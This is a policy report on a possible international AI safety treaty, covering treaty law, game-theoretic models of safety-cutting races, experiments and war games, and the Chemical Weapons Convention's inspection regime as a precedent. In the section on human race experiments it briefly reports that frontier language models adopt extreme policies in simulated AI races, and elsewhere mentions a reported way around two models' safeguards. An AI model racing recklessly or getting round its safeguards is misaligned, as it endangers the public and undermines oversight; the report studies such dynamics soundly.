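# An international AI safety treaty built on security, transparency and equity: can safety be put ahead of competitive speed?

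## What an AI safety treaty would require, and of whom

An AI safety treaty would be a written agreement among states to control the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, and the handful of companies that train them. As of 4 December 2026, no treaty limits the development of such models. The Council of Europe has adopted a binding convention on AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Other efforts are still proposals. Singapore wants a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026), and the UN Secretary-General wants a framework for managing AI risks within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

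Such a treaty would have to solve a problem of timing. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, and its testers find that, with the right prompting, the model gives a novice working help towards making a dangerous virus. The repair will take three months, and the nearest rival is two months behind. If the developer waits, the rival gets to market a month before it, possibly with the same fault, since nobody has made the rival look for it. The developer then loses its lead, and the delay may protect no one. A rule that held both companies to the same tests and the same repair would prevent most of that loss, because a rival with the same fault would also need three months to fix it.

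Whether the rule has to be international depends on where the rival is. If both companies in the example are in California, an American law would be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are American, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese, Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could impose the three-month repair on all its developers and still lead by four months. It probably could not do so three times in a row without losing its lead, and the case for a treaty begins roughly at that point. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover most of the developers near the front. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes such a two-state agreement from a multilateral treaty with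 its own inspectors, which would need more institutions but could also cover the places where a developer might move.

### How a treaty binds a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making and leaving treaties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

Negotiators first settle a text, and governments then sign it. If the text calls for ratification, signing does not yet bind the state. It expresses willingness to continue, and the time before ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it will need, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear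 that it will not join. A state that signed a cap on the size of training runs and then rushed through the largest run in history before ratifying would have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

Ratification makes a state a party once the treaty is in force. The drafters choose the conditions for entry into force, and if they choose none, every negotiating state must consent first. An AI treaty that needed only forty ratifications, for example, could come into force without the United States or China, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it would create no obligations for either country unless that country consented. Requiring both to ratify would avoid this, but would let either one keep the treaty from coming into force.

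A state can also ratify with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some provision. The drafters may forbid reservations, and even if they do not, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are reciprocal. If China excluded its military laboratories from inspection and the United States accepted this, the United States could refuse China the same inspections. The two states' obligations to each other could then be much weaker than the treaty's text suggests.

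A party may withdraw from a treaty as the text provides, or with the consent of all the others. If the text has no exit clause, Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke, who imagines a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, recommends four months. He worries that an outsider that had been well behind could get enough chips to train at the cap and start building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so parties with a four-month exit could respond before the outsider drew level. Four months is short for a treaty (the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that earlier researchers had compared), but still longer than the three-month repair in the example. A government therefore could not get its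 company out of the delay by giving notice on the day the testers reported the fault.

Finke also suggests that such an outsider might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify leaving a treaty under Article 62. This seems doubtful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and people are already writing papers about this possibility.

Article 26 obliges parties to perform a treaty in good faith, but if one stays in and cheats, the remedies in Article 60 mostly allow the others to stop performing it too. After a material breach, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend it between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret training run well above an agreed cap plausibly would, any of the others may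 suspend its own obligations. That would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent, but Article 60 lets the drafters write in a better remedy. Finke assumes a harder case, in which no party has the technical means to halt another's AI development, and concludes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### How a treaty reaches a company

Companies such as OpenAI cannot ratify a treaty. The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, and a company does not become a party to a treaty by signing a declaration next to a president. If a treaty requires developers to test their models, each state party must therefore find the legal means to make its developers do so.

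Governments usually carry out treaty obligations by passing a statute. *United States*, Tam's survey of American rules for AI developers, describes what current statutes cover. California requires large developers to report critical incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangers they test for and how they respond. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Federal safeguards are largely voluntary, and bills that would require audits and create a way to shut down dangerous systems have not passed. If the United States ratified a treaty requiring such a shutdown power, Congress would very likely have to create it. If Congress didn't, the country would be in breach, because Article 27 bars a party from using its own law as an excuse.

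Governments can also use licences, for example by requiring a permit before a training run above a certain size. Or they can write safety conditions into their purchasing contracts and the terms on which they lend public computing power, though these conditions bind only the companies that want the deal.

Governments can also order companies to restrict access to their models. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A state can evidently stop a frontier model quickly. The same article noted questions about the evidence behind the restriction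 and how anyone could review it, which would be much harder to answer if an international body had given the order.

The weak point of such a treaty is its territorial scope. By default, a treaty applies to the whole territory of each party, so a determined developer could avoid it by renting a data centre in a state that has not joined. To prevent this, the drafters could oblige parties to regulate their companies abroad as well, or to control the export of chips.

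### Security, transparency and equity

This report uses the same three requirements to assess treaties, laws and pledges that otherwise have little in common. No existing treaty uses these requirements as its headings.

**Security** is the requirement to prevent large-scale harm from AI and to protect models and chips from theft or misuse. For example, a treaty could require each party to ensure that its developers keep the weights of their most capable models (the numbers that make up a trained model) on systems that meet an agreed standard against theft. Governments find protection against theft and misuse fairly easy to endorse. On 16 November 2026, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a commitment to protect sensitive AI technology and its supporting infrastructure, according to The National's *AI needs more than market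 forces to keep it safe* (2026). Protecting a model from theft slows its owner down much less than holding it back because it is dangerous.

**Transparency** requires disclosing enough about AI development for others to judge its risks and check compliance. For example, a treaty could require a developer to notify an inspectorate before any training run above an agreed size and to submit its safety test results before release.

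**Equity** requires states to share benefits, burdens and decisions fairly, including with states that have no frontier developer. Parties that host such developers might have to give the others access to AI services at cost. Many governments have already endorsed the sentiment in the preamble to the New Delhi declaration, which holds that AI's promise is best realised only when humanity shares the benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Equity also has a practical purpose. Governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes the sharpest division as the one between developed and developing countries. A country with no frontier developer has little to lose from a cap on training, but it also has little reason to turn away a company that wants to build a data centre there to avoid the cap, so the treaty needs to offer it something.

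These requirements conflict. A full report on how testers got a model to help with a virus could show a malicious reader how to do the same. An inspector who can confirm the size of a training run may also learn the developer's methods, which a rival state would want. One compromise is to publish only harmless findings, but the most important findings are often sensitive, so the public record would tend to omit what a worried neighbour most wants to see. A confidential inspectorate could see more if both sides trusted it.

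Sharing models has a similar problem. Biometric Update pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they leave the developer's control. A state that shares its best models to be fair may therefore also be sharing them with whoever steals or misuses them next. Access over the internet is safer because the developer can cut off a dangerous user, but it can also cut off a whole country. After the 18 days in June, a government that had accepted such access in exchange for restraint would want to know who could withdraw it.

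### A general promise and a safety priority

Governments have promised many times to value AI safety, but none of the four global AI summits produced a binding declaration. The summits were held at Bletchley Park in 2023, then in Seoul and Paris, and most recently in New Delhi in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the Delhi declaration at its adoption, but it contained no concrete commitments and pointed to voluntary initiatives.

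A more recent and more detailed promise is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French president's office published on 9 November 2026. It commits policy makers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. These mechanisms are worth having, but a duty to build them doesn't oblige developers to use them. The developer with the three-month fault could install one and still release the model the same day.

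A safety priority here means a duty to delay or stop an AI project when safety conditions are unmet, even if a rival gains. The rule has to specify a trigger, an action and someone with the authority to order it. For the fault in the example, it might read: if tests before release show that a model gives substantial help towards a biological weapon, the developer must withhold it until the national AI safety institute (a state body that tests advanced models) has repeated the tests and found the fault gone. The head of the institute could order this regardless of what competitors are doing. Without the trigger, the company decides whether its fault is serious. Without the action, it can publish a warning and carry on. If nobody outside the company has authority, the decision falls to people who could lose their lead by delaying.

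The trigger for imposing a limit is the hard part to draft. Finke discusses the conditions for relaxing a limit and finds that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. The same holds for imposing one. Anyone who can measure computing power can tell whether a training run exceeds a fixed size, but size is only a rough guide to danger, and better data and algorithms keep improving models below the cap. "When experts judge the risk unacceptable" is closer to what people care about, but two governments could still be arguing over whether that condition had been met when one of them released its model.

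### Four questions for every case

The treaties, laws and pledges that follow differ so much in form that it helps to compare what each one requires and of whom, how compliance is checked, and what happens after a breach.

The Paris Call asks for shared evaluation methods, alerts about serious incidents, and accountability from developers. It addresses governments and companies together, so it is not always clear who has to act first. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the text as non-binding and reports that, for checking, the signatories plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, limited to non-sensitive information. The French announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions for a breach, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

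A more ambitious treaty could fail at verification without anyone noticing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that there is still no structured way to judge whether the proposed agreements are enforceable, and offers one. Its test is whether all capacity sufficient to break the agreement is under control. To meet it, the parties have to stop anyone from acquiring powerful chips outside the system, find the chips already outside it, and keep those inside from leaving. Each of these tasks gets harder with time, because the computing power needed for a dangerous capability may fall. The paper uses "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing power at which a given policy stops working. Inspectors who can find a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city may be unable to find one that fits in an office building. A treaty that is enforceable when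 signed could therefore become unenforceable within a few years.

A treaty works through states, so a company's violation and a state's violation need different responses. If the developer releases its faulty model anyway and its government withdraws the model and fines the company, the company has broken national law and the treaty has worked roughly as intended. If the government does nothing, perhaps because it too would rather be first, the state itself has breached the treaty and other states have to respond. A fine may not deter the company if being first is worth more than the fine, because the company can treat it as a cost of the launch.

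## Why competitors cut safety: a model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how the wish to be first leads developers to cut safety. Economists still cite the model, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

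A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins without causing a disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

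μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but teams' capabilities typically differ by several, so skimping rarely changes the result. If μ is 0.1, a team that drops every precaution beats even the most capable rival that takes them all.

### How much safety the teams choose

In the first case, no team knows any capability, including its own. AI researchers in 2013, for example, knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position. The task is to find a Nash equilibrium, which here is a safety level s that no team wants to leave if all the others choose it.

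If every team chooses safety s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, the result changes only if that team was behind its best rival by less than ε. Since capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, the chance of that is about ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.

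The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and that win now ends in disaster with an extra probability of ε, so the cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) is above 1, the teams take full precautions, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

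With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the five teams dislike losing half as much (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to 60%, and at e = 0.2 it falls to zero.

In the first example, each team wins half the time and half of those wins go well, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5, but neither can bring that about alone. Against a fully careful rival, a team does best with a safety level of about 0.82, which raises its own payoff from 0.5 to 0.54 and lowers the rival's to 0.33. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and the sequence settles at 0.5. Safety falls this far without either team having to decide to be reckless, a process Armstrong and colleagues describe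 as a ratchet.

### What a treaty could change

A treaty might affect three quantities in the formula, of which the number of racers is the easiest to understand. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by encouraging teams to merge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result from a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same industry-wide pool among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI (AI with general, roughly human-level ability) to leave them worse off. A treaty could limit the number of racers by keeping newcomers out, but countries without a frontier developer would, with some justification, see that as a cartel.

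Equity improves safety in this model mainly by lowering e. The n teams take full precautions when ne is no greater than μ. With μ = 1 and five teams, each team must value a rival's safe success at least 80% as much as its own. If the prize were a fixed sum of money, the winner could keep at most 24% and would have to give each of the other four teams 19%. With two teams, the winner could keep two thirds. Countries give away far smaller shares in foreign aid. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same race model to a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits.

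Assuming a fixed sum is probably too pessimistic for some of the benefits. If an AI designs a malaria vaccine, the losing country can use it without leaving less for the winner. For military power, the assumption is too optimistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If governments think this way, a share of the profits will not reassure them much. They would want a guarantee that the winner will leave them alone, but that is harder to write than a profit-sharing agreement, and they would find it much harder to believe.

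The remaining quantity, μ, depends largely on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods where risk-taking brings little advantage. A treaty could have a similar effect by making it less useful to skimp on safety. If an outside institute must test every model before release, a developer that skips its own tests may save no time, because the institute will find the fault and send the model back. This works for commercial releases but does much less about a model that its developer uses internally to build the next one.

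### When more information raises the danger

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues is rather unfavorable to transparency. It compares three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The first case is always at least as safe as the other two.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. At e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 therefore takes a 90% risk of disaster. The risk in this model is close to its highest when two teams are closely matched and both know the gap between them.

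If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker a team is, the more it gambles. Disaster then becomes likely only when the winner itself is weak, which means that all the teams are. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas with μ = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
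| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Sharing the prize generously enough to bring e down to 0.2 reduces the danger to zero only in the first column, where the teams do not know how capable they are. Developers now run capability tests throughout training, so the middle column describes them better than the first.

The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, where publishing everyone's capability either makes no difference or helps. But in another case, with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, publishing capability raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. Whether a treaty should make developers publish how capable their models are would therefore depend on e and μ, which nobody has measured.

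In this model, the teams learn how capable their rivals are but not how careful they are being. They could not respond to information about care anyway, because each team chooses only once. A treaty's inspectors would mostly check how careful developers are, such as whether they ran the tests and repaired the fault, and the model gives no reason to hide this. It does give a reason to send results about capability to an inspectorate instead of publishing them in a league table. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, however, since a test of whether an AI system can help with a virus also tests how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

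### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had. A stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who waits for it alone goes hungry, so each may settle for a hare. A hunter who expects the other to join does best by joining too, so the hunters need confidence in each other rather than the change in payoffs that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

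The difference matters for a treaty, and the race model can produce either game. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, and let them choose only between full safety and one lower level. A team's expected payoffs are then:

| Lower safety level | Both stay fully safe | Team cuts alone | Team stays safe, rival cuts | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

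The small cut to safety creates a prisoner's dilemma. A team gains by cutting whether its rival stays safe (0.54 versus 0.50) or also cuts (0.40 versus 0.32). The large cut creates a stag hunt. A team that makes it wins the race more often but spoils too many of those wins, so it gains only if its rival is also cutting.

Inspectors are more likely to notice a developer that has skipped its safety tests altogether than one that stopped them a fortnight early, but the temptation is to stop early. Lower enmity reduces this temptation too. At e = 0.5, a team that makes the small cut against a careful rival gets 0.70, while one that stays careful gets 0.75.

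*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models into strategic dilemmas, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is more pessimistic about the race as a whole, arguing that if security means being ahead and safety work slows a country down, every country will cut safety to the minimum it can tolerate.

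That conclusion holds only if the danger is smaller or more distant than the danger of losing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual label and lets readers enter their own probability of doom with sliders. The sliders are a good idea because, at some probability, racing stops being worthwhile even against a rival that races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly suggests in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But governments would first have to agree roughly on the probability. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the observation that the United States and China are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic.

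### Races with more than one round

Real developers make safety choices repeatedly rather than once, as they release a model every few months, earn money from it, and watch what their competitors do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race as many rounds. In each round, teams choose whether to follow safety precautions. They share the market in proportion to their speed, and a disaster becomes more likely each time the eventual winner skips the precautions.

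*To regulate or not* (2019) adds a simple form of monitoring to such a race. With some probability, others find out that a team has skipped its precautions, and that team earns nothing in that round. Suppose there are two teams, and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If only one team skips them, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Ignoring the cost of the precautions, a one-in-six chance of discovery is enough to cancel that gain.

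One in six is encouragingly low, but that figure depends on buyers being able to refuse the product afterwards. If the prize is an AI that gives its owner a lasting military advantage, finding out later may not help anyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) probably offers the most useful of the newer models for judging a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In their model, two firms race in continuous time, choosing their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a rate g, which is slower than full speed. While the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm that keeps level with safety knowledge is "pacing", and one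 that always goes at full speed is racing.

The outcome depends on the size of the risk. In the model, α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, β measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers them, and g is the speed of a firm that chooses safety, as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is constant and below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by breaking away. If the risk is constant and above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these boundaries, the firms can settle into either pacing or racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

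The middle range is in effect a stag hunt. Both firms prefer mutual pacing, but a leader that slows down is worse off if its rival never does. In one of the paper's examples, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Even this small gap is enough to keep both firms racing. A treaty could help a great deal in this range by giving each firm a reason to believe the other will slow down too.

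A treaty would also have to let competitors see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases an AI model. With the same profit figures, their discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, their formulas give a firm a value of 0.40 under mutual pacing, 0.34 if it breaks away and is noticed at once, and 0.42 if it breaks away and is never noticed. Breaking away becomes the better choice once detection takes longer than about 0.6 of their model's unit of time, a figure that should not be converted into months.

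Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model but makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, because firms in the later model can respond to what they see, and each holds back for fear of that response. A treaty would resemble the later model as long as its parties could still catch up with one that cheated. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning, and that verification probably helps by making a large lead hard to build.

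*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, and secrecy tends to lengthen the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by embedding outside evaluators in the company. Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. In their model, firms also know how large the risk is and how far safety work has progressed. A real developer that believes the risk is below the lower boundary will race, even if an inspector confirms that its rival is behaving well.

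### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants and analysed data from 338 of them. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of ending the race.

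People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had expected them to. A player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead.

This suggests that telling developers about the danger may do less than showing them that their rivals are being careful. The evidence is fairly thin, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it is a poor model of a disaster that hurts everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models adopt extreme policies in such races, so language models are no substitute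 for human players.

Role-playing games include more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but some at conferences had up to 60. The players formed four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose their policies and research, some of it in secret, and the facilitator decided what happened, often with dice.

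Cooperation was rare and usually happened when a government took over its companies or formed a partnership with them. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying. More work on verification made cheating harder, but usually at least one party cheated anyway. Deals negotiated in the last turns mostly failed. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

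The games that went better had early agreement on the danger, pauses before the most advanced AI, or coordination between the states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think guaranteeing each side's autonomy was critical. In the race model, such a guarantee lowers e for a government that fears for its survival if it comes second.

The facilitators never saw a team delay deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern. They explicitly offered the option to delay in almost every game, and many players already knew about AI risks. Company teams spent a good deal of time persuading governments that safety was important, then cut corners near the end.

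This record is weak evidence about how often real governments would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly report frequencies as "common" or "usually". They recruited largely by word of mouth, so the players representing China's leaders were often young, well-educated Europeans or Americans. The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it could hardly have shown companies holding back by default.

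The setting probably also makes players more reckless. If a team deploys in the closing minutes, the others have no turns left to punish it, and no player has to live with the consequences of a bad dice roll. Real governments would have to live with them, and they would have years to build the inspections that the players tried to improvise in an afternoon.

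## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a treaty that inspects private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It is probably the best existing model for inspecting AI developers, because its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, visit ordinary commercial factories as well as military sites. The convention had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

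Eight parties declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed them by 2023, according to India's national authority for the convention, NACWC. The United States finished last, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. People living near some depots had objected to incineration, and Congress required a search for other methods. The United States did put safety ahead of a treaty deadline, but no rival gained from the delay, so the case is weak evidence of how governments would act in a race.

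### How the treaty reaches a company

Article VII of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each party to pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. These laws must also cover the party's citizens abroad, but need not cover its companies there. An executive who moved production of a nerve agent to a non-member country would therefore risk prosecution at home even if the firm did not. An AI treaty could borrow this rule to deter developers from renting a data centre in a country that has not joined.

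Under Article VI, each party must also declare its relevant chemical plants every year and admit inspectors. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 passes these duties on to companies, universities and individuals, who must supply information and give access to their sites. The government's national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year and sends their data to the OPCW, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

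A company's reporting duties depend on the chemicals it handles. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with very few peaceful uses. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, but that industry doesn't make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Large plants that make other organic chemicals must also register, because someone could use their equipment to make weapons.

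| Chemicals at a commercial site | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

### One factory, from declaration to report

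Suppose a British ink factory uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, so it is listed in Schedule 2. At 15 tonnes, the factory is above the thresholds for both declaration and routine inspection. At 5 tonnes, it would only have to declare its use.

By early November, Britain must tell the OPCW about the factory's planned activities for the coming year. The declaration includes the owner, the exact address, the amount of thiodiglycol, its purpose, and the main activities of each plant on the site that uses it. If further work with the chemical is planned later, Britain must declare that work at least five days before it begins. After the year ends, Britain has until the end of March to report what the factory actually used.

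The first inspection comes within a year of the first declaration, on a date the OPCW picks so that the factory cannot predict it. Factory staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, and the inspectors then have up to 96 hours for their work. They look for any Schedule 1 chemical and check that consumption matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use. To do this, they compare deliveries with production records, follow the feed lines to the reaction vessels and look at the waste. They can question staff in the presence of government officials. If they want a sample, a representative of the factory or the government normally takes it while the inspectors watch, and Britain can keep a duplicate.

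Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with British officials and the staff responsible for the site. They write a confidential final report within ten days. The report, with any comments the British government adds, goes to the OPCW's Director-General no later than 30 days after the inspection. If anything in it is unclear or inconsistent, the Director-General asks Britain to explain and takes serious doubts to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The OPCW does not punish the company, because that is Britain's responsibility.

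An agreement between Britain and the OPCW normally sets how often inspectors return to the ink factory, with a maximum of twice a year. Inspectors visit most plants far less often. Plants handling Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals share a limit of 20 inspections a year per country, or three plus 5% of the country's declared sites if that is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would get at most 20 visits a year, an average of one per site every 50 years.

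Britain had three industry inspections in 2025, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported no unresolved issues. India had 22 in 2023, according to NACWC. In 2015, Diplomat Magazine put the usual worldwide number at 241 a year. The OPCW had just completed its 3,000th industry inspection, and more than 80 countries had plants it could inspect. The visits may well keep honest companies careful about their records, but they are less useful against a company with something to hide, because such a company would be unlikely to declare it.

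### Trade secrets

An inspector who follows the feed lines through the ink factory could learn a lot about how its ink is made. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex therefore requires inspectors to request only the information they need and forbids them to record anything they notice by chance that is unrelated to compliance. The government can point out sensitive equipment or documents that are unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. Plans and photographs of the site can stay locked up there.

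OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose confidential information continues after that. If one of them leaks a secret, the Director-General must investigate and punish the offender, and in serious cases can waive the person's immunity from prosecution. However, the OPCW accepts no liability, so a company that lost a valuable formula could not claim its losses from the organisation, and this would probably concern AI developers.

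Other governments can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites. The list gives each site's owner, address, main activities and the names of its chemicals, but omits the quantities it uses and its production capacity. Governments therefore learn enough to ask questions but not enough to copy the business. For AI, the equivalent might be a list of who is training large models and where, without the methods or test results.

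### Why the industry agreed

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, helped negotiators design the inspections and then campaigned for the Senate to ratify the treaty. Its members wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, help write the inspection rules, and protect their export markets.

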